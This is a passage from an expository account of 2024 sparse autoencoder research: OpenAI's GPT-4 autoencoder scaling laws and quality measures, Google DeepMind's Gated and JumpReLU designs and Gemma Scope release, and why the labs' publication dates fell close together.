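A budget of one ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining gives a normalised error of about 0.31. A budget 100 times larger gives about 0.24.

Computation-optimal training makes sense for language models, because developers mainly care about the predictions. Gao and colleagues doubted that it was the right target for autoencoders, because researchers want the latents and use reconstruction only as a means of obtaining them. A lower reconstruction error at a greater width also may not indicate better latents, since a wider autoencoder can convey more information about each activation just through the choice of latents. There are about $2^{522}$ ways to choose 32 active latents from $2^{20}$, and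 about $2^{650}$ ways to choose them from $2^{24}$.

Training to convergence takes a lot of computation. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew approximately as $N^{0.65}$, so an autoencoder 16 times as wide would need about 6 times as many tokens. Each token would also require about 16 times as much computation, for a total increase of nearly 100 times. The average latent would still be active on fewer tokens during training, about 38% as many if $k$ stayed the same. The researchers noted that this trend must eventually break down, because each latent would have almost no data to learn from. They thought the best training length in practice would lie between those of the two methods.

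### The joint law for width and sparsity

For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to both the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term falls as the autoencoder gets wider. The second, which the paper calls the irreducible loss, does not depend on width, so widening the autoencoder cannot bring the total loss below it.

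For $k$ = 32, $\ln k$ is 3.466, and the formula simplifies to

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

Increasing the number of latents from $2^{20}$ (about a million) to $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) lowers the first term from 0.157 to 0.100 and the total from 0.356 to 0.299. Making the autoencoder 16 times as wide therefore removes about a third of the reducible error, but only 16% of the total.

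| Latents | Reducible error, k = 32 | Floor, k = 32 | Total, k = 32 | Total, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 2^20 (1.0 million) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2^24 (16.8 million) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 2^30 (1.1 billion) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

According to the formula, quadrupling $k$ at $2^{20}$ latents lowers the error more than making the autoencoder 16 times as wide. Extra width helps more when $k$ is larger, because the coefficient of $\ln k \,\ln n$ is negative. The formula applies only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number. The published plot covers widths of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the rows for a million latents and above are extrapolations.

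The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a wide enough autoencoder could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly, but they included it because it made the formulas fit much better. They tentatively suggest that some parts of an activation have little structure. When they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removed less than 3% of the error on noise but about 16% on GPT-2 small's activations. If activations contain some such noise, its contribution to the error would look almost constant over any practical range of widths.

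The size of the floor is uncertain because the two formulas for GPT-4 activations give different values. The formula for $L(C)$ levels off at 0.09, but the joint law's floor is 0.20 at $k$ = 32 and 0.16 at $k$ = 512, the largest $k$ plotted. The floor is therefore safer to treat as a feature of each fit than as a measurement of how much noise GPT-4 contains.

Within the GPT-4 family, with $k$ fixed at 32, autoencoders trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. In its announcement, OpenAI said a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might require billions or trillions of latents.

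A smooth decline in error does not prove that the additional latents represent new concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analysed two ways a power law could arise. In the favourable case, each concept needs one latent, and an autoencoder learns the most common concepts first. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the error from the missing concepts falls as $N^{-a}$, where $N$ is the number of latents, and every additional latent represents a new concept.

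In the unfavourable case, some features are continuous shapes, such as a circle, which an autoencoder can cover more finely with extra latents. If the error on each shape falls as $n^{-b}$ and $b$ is smaller than $a$, the total error still follows a power law, but the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. With $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.05, an autoencoder 16 times as wide finds only about 7 times as many features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real autoencoders behave this way. Their best evidence against it came from artificial shapes whose points varied in strength as well as position, as they expect of real features. On these shapes, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension.

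### Four measures of quality

An autoencoder can have low reconstruction error without having useful latents. Gao and colleagues gave the example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k$ = 1, which could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but its latents would reveal nothing about structure. The group therefore looked for measures that better reflect what researchers want from latents.

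The measure they call downstream loss tests how much of the model's ability survives reconstruction. The researchers replace the activation in the residual stream with the autoencoder's version, run the remaining layers, and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Earlier papers compared this with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

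By this standard, the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents scores 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero destroys so much information that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if the model's loss were normally 2 and rose to 12 when the activation was set to zero, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small next to 10, but language models improve so slowly with additional computation that it could leave the model no better than one trained with much less.

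Gao and colleagues preferred to measure reconstruction quality by the pretraining compute needed to reach the same loss. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% as much compute. This figure gives a much clearer idea of what the autoencoder misses. Much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a weaker model lies in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so a readable set of latents does not yet explain GPT-4.

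The probe measure tests whether the autoencoder has latents for concepts the researchers expect to find. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a passage, the occupation of a named person, and whether a text is in base64. For each task, they trained a one-variable classifier on each latent and recorded the lowest loss. A low average across the tasks means many of the 61 concepts have a latent that tracks them well.

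On GPT-2 small, wider autoencoders generally did better, and the score improved as $k$ rose, then got worse. On GPT-4, the score improved during training even though the autoencoder never saw the task labels. The latents also outperformed individual dimensions of the residual stream, whose best average loss was 0.600, while always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.693. The test takes little compute, but it depends on the researchers' assumptions about which concepts a model ought to represent, and they described it as quite noisy.

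The paper's explainability measure tests how well a simple description fits a latent, using both recall and precision. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the description predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. Previous automated scores depended too much on recall. In earlier OpenAI work, for example, the explanation "stop" was far too broad for a unit that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but it still received a high score. This problem gets worse as wider autoencoders produce more specific latents.

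Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the judge was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which describes a latent as a set of token patterns. The method takes a passage that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces tokens one at a time to test which ones matter, and marks the others as wildcards. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 examples to build each description and another 16 to measure recall. The description of one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another latent, the scores were 0.06 and 0.05, so token patterns hardly described it.

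On GPT-2 small, descriptions worked best for autoencoders with many latents but few active at once. The researchers also ran the model with each latent's value replaced by the value its description predicted. In the best case, GPT-2 small then predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous token. Token patterns still did not explain most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed.

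Ablation sparsity measures how widely removing a latent affects the model's predictions. If a latent represents a distinct step in the model's computation, removing it should change only a few predictions. The researchers set one latent to zero and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed at that position and later ones, over 16 positions in total. They subtracted the median change at each position, combined the results into one list $v$, and computed $(\lVert v \rVert_1 / \lVert v \rVert_2)^2$, which estimates how many entries were affected. If 10 entries out of 100 change by 1 and the rest by 0, the result is $(10/\sqrt{10})^2 = 10$, or 10% of the list.

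By this measure, removing a latent from GPT-2 small affected a sizeable part of the vocabulary, 10–14%. The effect was still more focused than that of removing one dimension of the residual stream, which affected about 60%, close to the value for random numbers.

More latents generally improved all four measures. A larger $k$ improved probe scores and made the latents' effects more focused, but it made token-pattern descriptions worse. These trends no longer held on GPT-2 small at $k$ = 512, which is close to the model's 768 dimensions. Many latents became active on a large share of tokens, and their effects became harder to interpret. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, including the tests of descriptions and ablation effects. The paper reports downstream and probe results for GPT-4.

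The paper also gives examples of individual latents. In GPT-2 small, one responded when an unexpected token broke a repeated pattern, and another responded to text inside quotation marks, especially nested ones. When Gao and colleagues clamped a profanity latent to negative values, GPT-2 small produced much less profanity, though it still copied some from the prompt. In GPT-4 they found more complex latents, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. One example in OpenAI's announcement was a latent for descriptions of people or things as flawed.

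### Limits and contents of the release

Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear concept. OpenAI wrote that many latents either had no clear pattern or also responded to text unrelated to the concept they seemed to represent, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was correct.

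The researchers also lacked the computing power to train the largest autoencoder to convergence, so they left it out of the consistent series behind the $L(N)$ results. All experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show some of GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Such passages can't show the model keeping track of an argument over several pages, for instance.

They also thought that using exactly $k$ latents on every token was probably not ideal. In the example above, an activation with both citations and dialogue required two latents, but $k$ = 1 allowed only one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed choosing the largest values across a whole batch of tokens instead. A batch of $B$ tokens then has $Bk$ active latents, and complex tokens can use more of them than simple ones. This improved reconstruction at the same average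 sparsity, but the paper did not directly test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

Dead latents can still occur in such variants. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, found more of them in BatchTopK autoencoders at an average of 15 active latents per token, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as live. Despite the 7% result, the remedies may therefore not work as well with other data and settings.

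OpenAI released the paper, its code, and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on its page *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*. They cover every layer of the model, and different versions read from different components. One that Neuronpedia describes in detail has 131,072 latents and decomposes the output of the neurons in a single layer. Because GPT-2 small is also public, anyone can run these autoencoders on new text, change a latent, and observe the effect on the model.

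For GPT-4, OpenAI provided only an online viewer, which shows passages that activate each of the 16 million latents. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the GPT-4 autoencoder, and as Barez and colleagues note, GPT-4 is not public. Outside researchers could read the examples and judge whether a latent seemed to have a clear meaning, but they could not test it on their own text, clamp it, or check the finding that GPT-4 performs like a model trained with a tenth of the computation when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

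## Google DeepMind's training methods and Gemma Scope, April to August 2024

OpenAI avoided shrinkage by dropping the sparsity penalty and fixing the number of active latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published a different solution in April, the Gated sparse autoencoder, which keeps an L1 penalty but lets it affect only which latents are active. The team's second method, JumpReLU, followed in July and penalizes each active latent by the same amount, whatever its value. The team used JumpReLU to train the hundreds of autoencoders in Gemma Scope.

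### The Gated sparse autoencoder

In the basic design, one calculation does two jobs. A latent is active if its output is above zero, and the size of the output is its strength. Only the first job needs a penalty, but the L1 penalty affects both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave each job its own path through the encoder:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

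The first factor, the gate, is 1 for each latent whose weighted sum is positive and 0 for the others. The second factor estimates each latent's strength. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, so a latent is 0 whenever its gate is 0.

Two full encoder matrices would make the autoencoder 50% larger, so each latent uses the same encoder direction in both paths, and only the scale and the added constant differ. An autoencoder with $M$ latents then has just $2M$ more parameters than the basic design. Fully separate matrices did slightly worse in a test on a one-layer model.

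The gate is difficult to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. The loss therefore uses the gate's weighted sums, $\pi_{\mathrm{gate}}$, before they become zeros and ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\mathrm{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\mathrm{gate}})) \rVert_2^2$$

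The first term of the loss is the ordinary reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, now applied only to the gate. The third measures how well the gate's own values would reconstruct the activation, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that this term does not train the decoder. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the method on the AI Alignment Forum, their co-author Rohin Shah explained that without the third term, only the penalty would train the gate, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to switch every latent off.

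In the earlier example of an HTTP request with the activation (3, 4), the HTTP latent should be 5. With $\lambda$ = 1, the penalty shrinks the gate's value to 4.5, as in the basic design. But the gate only turns the latent on or off, and any value above zero turns it on. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can return 5, and the decoder reconstructs (3, 4) exactly.

### Tests of the gate

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and basic autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. A Gated autoencoder needs up to 50% more computation per training step because its decoder runs twice. For a fair comparison, they gave the basic autoencoders 50% more latents, usually 196,608 compared with 131,072 for the Gated ones.

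In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a basic autoencoder with 27.8 active latents per token raised the model's loss from 2.543 to 3.028. A Gated autoencoder produced almost the same loss, 3.029, with 12.3 active latents. From this comparison, the paper concludes that Gated autoencoders need about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. The basic autoencoder's reconstructions were also about 12% too small, while the Gated one's were within 1% of the right size.

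The comparison was less clear at other layers. At layer 6, fewer than 40% of the latents in each basic autoencoder were alive, compared with more than 90% in most of the Gated ones, so part of the difference there may come from basic autoencoders that trained badly. At layer 27, most latents died in both designs. The team still relied on resampling, the 2023 remedy for dead latents, and described latent death as unpredictable.

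Correcting shrinkage explained only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained basic autoencoders and relearned only the scale and constant that set each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap with the Gated design remained. The penalty had therefore also led the basic autoencoders to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. This fits Wright and Sharkey's earlier finding that shrinkage caused only part of the damage.

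The evidence on interpretability was weaker. Raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability to those from basic autoencoders. They also noted that basic autoencoders have many weakly active latents, and that removing these after training might close some of the gap in sparsity.

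### JumpReLU's threshold and penalty

Because the two paths share a direction, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a single path with a different activation function, which the researchers call JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta$. The April paper includes a hypothetical example to give intuition for why this helps. In the example, interference from other concepts makes a latent's weighted sum noisy. The sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the latent's concept is absent, and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present.

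A ReLU with a threshold of 0 gives the right strengths, but the latent is active on half of the tokens where the concept is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces these false alarms to 16% of those tokens. But ReLU subtracts the threshold from the sum, so a sum of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects that value but turns 3 into 4 and 1.5 into 1. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 has the same 16% false alarm rate, keeps the latent active on 98% of the tokens where the concept is present, and leaves sums of 1.5, 2 and 3 unchanged.

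In their July paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the thresholds directly and replaced the L1 penalty with L0, the number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Every active latent now adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strong it is. On the HTTP token the penalty is the same at 4.5 as at 5, so the best value is 5. Leaving out a concept of strength $g$ adds $g^2$ to the error and removes $\lambda$ from the penalty, so a latent is worth using only when $g$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ = 1, a concept of strength 1.5 keeps its full value, whereas the L1 penalty would reduce it to 1.

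### A gradient for the threshold

The threshold has the same problem as L0, because moving it changes the loss only in jumps. If a latent's weighted sum is 5 on some token, moving its threshold from 2 to 2.01 changes neither the reconstruction nor the count of active latents. The loss changes only when the threshold passes 5. The gradient for the threshold is therefore exactly zero on almost any single token.

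The average loss over many tokens behaves differently. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.01 switches the latent off on the few tokens whose sums lie between those values, so the average changes slightly. For latent $i$, with weighted sum $\pi_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[ I_i(x) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

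The term with $I_i$ is the increase in reconstruction error from switching the latent off on tokens right at the threshold. Subtracting $\lambda$ accounts for the penalty that switching it off would remove. The last factor, $p_i(\theta_i)$, is the density of tokens at the threshold, because a small change in the threshold affects only those tokens. If the increase in error is larger than $\lambda$, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold; if it is smaller, training raises the threshold.

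The formula simplifies if only one latent is involved, its decoder direction has length 1, and its weighted sum equals the strength of the concept. At the threshold, $\hat{x}$ includes half of the latent's contribution, so $I_i = 2\theta(\theta - \theta/2) = \theta^2$, and the gradient is $(\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is $-0.75\,p(\theta)$ at a threshold of 0.5, so training raises the threshold, and $3\,p(\theta)$ at a threshold of 2, so training lowers it. The threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda} = 1$, the same dividing line as before.

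Training programs compute gradients one token at a time and then average them, which would still give zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this with a straight-through estimator, an established technique that leaves a function's output unchanged but substitutes an artificial slope when the program computes gradients. Here the slope is non-zero only in a narrow window around the threshold. Averaged over a batch of $N$ tokens, the resulting gradient is

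$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big( I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda \big)\, K\!\left( \frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon} \right)$$

In their experiments, $K$ is 1 for tokens within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and 0 for others. The sum is then a standard statistical estimate of the exact gradient, using these tokens in place of those exactly at the threshold.

Suppose the threshold in the one-latent example is 0.5, the window is 0.1 wide, and 20 of 1,000 tokens fall inside it, half on each side of the threshold. The estimated density is 20 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.2. $I_i$ is 0 for the tokens just above the threshold, where the reconstruction is perfect, and about 0.5 for those just below, so the average is 0.25. The estimated gradient is therefore (0.25 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.15. Because it is negative, training raises the threshold.

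Too wide a window biases the estimate, and too narrow a window makes it noisy because too few tokens fall inside. The researchers settled on a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. The penalty gives no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, which are trained only to reconstruct, so the thresholds alone control sparsity. The estimator also works with a penalty for departing from a chosen L0, which lets researchers set the average number of active latents in advance.

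On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the Gated design at every sparsity tested, and at least as well as OpenAI's TopK. It used no auxiliary loss, and few latents died even without resampling. Raters who judged 405 latents found the three designs similarly interpretable. However, JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did, and such latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 latents in an autoencoder of width 131,072.

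In the post *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* (19 July 2024), the team called JumpReLU only narrowly better than its rivals and invited researchers to apply for access to the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders before the full release.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Each transformer layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the MLP sublayer, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both sublayers, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For other autoencoder widths and other models, it trained only on the residual stream at selected layers.

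| Model | Layers | Widths at all three sites in every layer | Widths at selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,384 and 65,536 | 32,768 to 524,288 at layer 12; 1,048,576 at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16,384 and 131,072 | 32,768 to 524,288 at layer 20; 1,048,576 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | None | 131,072 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
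| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 42 | None | 16,384 and 131,072 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

Covering every layer of the two smaller models alone takes 408 autoencoders, one for each combination of 68 layers, three sites and two widths. Google DeepMind describes the main release as more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 when each sparsity setting is counted separately. It trained the narrowest autoencoders on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Researchers can use the range of widths at layers 12 and 20 to study how one latent in a narrow autoencoder splits into several in a wider one.

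Anyone can download the Gemma Scope weights under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets them reuse and modify the weights, including commercially, if they credit the source. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence. Google DeepMind also provided tutorials for loading the autoencoders and training new ones, a browser demonstration on Neuronpedia, and Mishax, its internal tool for reading Gemma's activations.

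Google DeepMind wanted autoencoders on every layer so that researchers could trace a model's computation from layer to layer. Anthropic's autoencoders all read from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they show which concepts are present there. Finding out how earlier layers produced those concepts requires autoencoders on those layers too. For similar work on the MLP sublayers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope includes transcoders, which predict a sublayer's output from its input.

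Gemma Scope covered small open models broadly but did not demonstrate the technique on a frontier model, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to do. The largest model it covered, Gemma 2 27B, had autoencoders at only three of its 46 layers. The autoencoders in the main release have a little over 30 million latents in total, about as many as Anthropic's largest autoencoder. The widest has about a million, one-sixteenth as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. Google has since released *Gemma Scope 2* for its Gemma 3 models.

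### Computing power and storage

Training one of these autoencoders takes a modest amount of compute. At a width of 131,072, a training step on 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 million steps, or roughly a day. The total compute was large because Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 autoencoders, including some with a million latents.

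Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much computation on Gemma Scope as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Google DeepMind also put the figure at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the computation needed to run the larger model whose predictions Gemma learned from.

Storage was the more unusual cost. An activation from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each one in 4 bytes. For one site and 8 billion tokens, the total is

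$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

which is about 104 tebibytes (TiB). Google DeepMind rounds this to 100. Gemma 2 9B has 126 sites of this kind, and Gemma 2 2B has 78 with smaller activations. By the team's estimate, all of them together need about 17 pebibytes (PiB), each of which is 1,024 TiB. The runs on 16 billion tokens, the activations from the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

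The alternative was to run Gemma again whenever an autoencoder needed data. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Running all of Gemma 2 9B therefore takes about 18 billion operations per token, while training an autoencoder of width 131,072 on the resulting activations takes about 6 billion. For a late layer, producing the activations could take about three times as much computation as training on them.

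The team wanted to reuse the same activations many times, to try different sparsity settings and retrain autoencoders at will. It calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Storage would make less sense for a group with limited disk space, or for one that knew all its settings in advance and could train everything in a single pass.

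Training also required fast disks. A batch of 4,096 activations from the 9B model is 56 mebibytes, so a training program that uses a batch every 45 milliseconds must read about 1.2 gibibytes per second. The team set up shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training programs. Academic groups would have struggled to match either the storage or the computing power, and the Gemma Scope report gives the cost of training a full suite as a reason for releasing one.

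### Sparsity, fidelity and the residual stream

Google DeepMind evaluated the autoencoders on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. It recorded L0, the normalised error and the rise in Gemma's prediction loss when reconstructions replaced the original activations. As expected, fidelity improved as L0 rose, and wider autoencoders had higher fidelity at the same L0.

Normalised error was roughly similar at all three sites, but the increase in Gemma's loss was consistently larger for the residual stream. Google DeepMind conjectures that this is because an attention or MLP sublayer adds only a small amount to the stream. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a sublayer's output has a length of 1. If the error in each reconstruction is 30% of the original's length, the sublayer's autoencoder changes the stream by 0.3, while the residual-stream autoencoder changes it by 3. The residual stream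 is also the only route by which later layers receive output from earlier ones.

The April results for Gemma-7B give an idea of the size of this effect. The table shows how much the model's loss rose with a Gated autoencoder in place at layer 20 and with that site set to zero.

| Site | Active latents per token | Added loss with autoencoder | Added loss with site set to zero | Fraction of loss recovered |
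|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 28.0 | 0.25 | 17.05 | 98.5% |
| MLP output | 24.4 | 0.018 | 0.146 | 87.8% |
| Attention output | 22.8 | 0.0035 | 0.030 | 88.2% |

The residual-stream autoencoder worsened Gemma's predictions the most but had the highest fraction of loss recovered. OpenAI's paper criticised the measure for this weakness, as did its first author, Leo Gao, in the discussion of the April post by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" but said it did not affect the comparison between Gated and basic autoencoders, since it rescales both in the same way. Gemma Scope avoids the problem by using the added loss itself as its main measure.

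The autoencoders' fidelity also depended on the text. Of the datasets tested, they added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, which contains multilingual records from the European Parliament. Google DeepMind suggested that Europarl had the highest added loss because the training text was mostly English. Researchers studying how Gemma handles other languages would therefore have less accurate reconstructions.

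Google DeepMind trained most of the autoencoders on the base versions of Gemma 2. To test whether these would also work on a chat model, the team generated 1,024 responses with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations using autoencoders trained on the base model and others trained on the chat model. The base-model autoencoders increased the loss only slightly more than the chat-model ones, although the gap in normalised error was larger. The team speculated that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and that the new features it adds have little effect on the next token.

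## What the close dates show about the labs' internal programmes

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 appeared 16 days after Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gemma Scope followed 55 days later. These dates invite an inference about what the companies were doing beforehand, in three steps:

1. Three companies published large sparse autoencoders within months of one another.
2. Each must therefore have had its own hidden programme, already well advanced when the first result came out.
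3. If any one company had not done the work, much the same result would have appeared anyway.

Step 1 is true if read loosely. Anthropic and OpenAI each decomposed one layer of a commercial model, while Google DeepMind covered smaller open models at hundreds of sites. All three found that the 2023 design, with fixes, works on much larger models. Steps 2 and 3 need more evidence, because only some of the reasons groups publish close together involve hidden or duplicated work.

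### Multiple discovery and four causes of close dates

Sociologists have studied such coincidences for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. *Social Change*, an early analysis of Ogburn's theory, describes his view that the existing culture makes inventions possible, and even inevitable, by supplying the materials and concepts that inventors use.

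In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more scientists make independently, even if they make it years apart. A simultaneous discovery requires only that two or more groups reach the same result at about the same time, whether or not they work independently. The 2024 releases could therefore be a simultaneous discovery without being a multiple.

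Two groups that had both read *Towards Monosemanticity* could still be independent of each other, as long as each would have reached its result without anything it learned from the other. Merton argued that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

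Close dates can have at least four causes, and each tends to leave different traces.

| Cause | What happens | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Each group solves the problem without help from the others | Signs of earlier work, different solutions, descriptions of work as concurrent |
| Shared public trigger | One publication prompts several groups to start | The same starting design and the same citations |
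| Exchange between groups | Groups pass on ideas or results while they work | Replications, comments on drafts, acknowledgements, moves of staff |
| Timed publication | A group brings its release forward, or holds it back, because of a rival | Unfinished experiments, late citations of the rival, the group's own account |

The causes can also combine. Several groups might start from the same paper and solve a problem separately, and then, when one publishes, the others might hurry to publish too.

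### How much outsiders could see

Whether a programme was hidden depends on what outsiders could have learned about it. A company may disclose a team's existence, goals and methods without releasing its latest results.

Anthropic published a great deal about its methods. In its April 2024 notes, it described its training recipe and scaling analysis, and reported that it had 17 people working on interpretability, in a field it estimated at perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide. It had hired 10 people in 2023 and was advertising for more. It did not disclose in the notes that the team was working on Claude 3 Sonnet or would scale its autoencoders to 34 million latents.

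In an April progress update, the Google DeepMind interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team wrote that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format. It also announced a forthcoming paper on an improved architecture, evidently the Gated sparse autoencoder.

Much of the update concerned Anthropic's suggestions. The team replicated "ghost grads", Anthropic's January method for reviving dead latents, and found it performed worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra loss by the proportion of dead latents made ghost grads competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried several ideas from Anthropic's February notes and adopted one, which changed a setting in the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights).

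The longer version, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, showed that much work remained. One of its experiments used autoencoders with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small. Replacing the activations with one autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, and most of the latents were dead. The researchers thought they probably could not find safety-relevant features in the relatively small models they were studying. Their Gated paper, released the same month, included models up to Gemma-7B.

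OpenAI was the least open of the three labs, but it had already released an interpretability tool called Transformer Debugger. Gao and colleagues list the tool among the earlier projects that trained sparse autoencoders on small open models, and five of their paper's nine authors are also credited on it.

On 23 April 2024, Glen Taggart, who worked outside the three companies' teams, published *ProLU*, which proposed a new activation function for sparse autoencoders. On a public forum, the user wuthejeff wrote that people at OpenAI had been working on "very similar things concurrently" and had taken a slightly different route (*All of wuthejeff's Comments + Replies*). Judging by the username, this was probably Jeff Wu, a co-author of the OpenAI paper.

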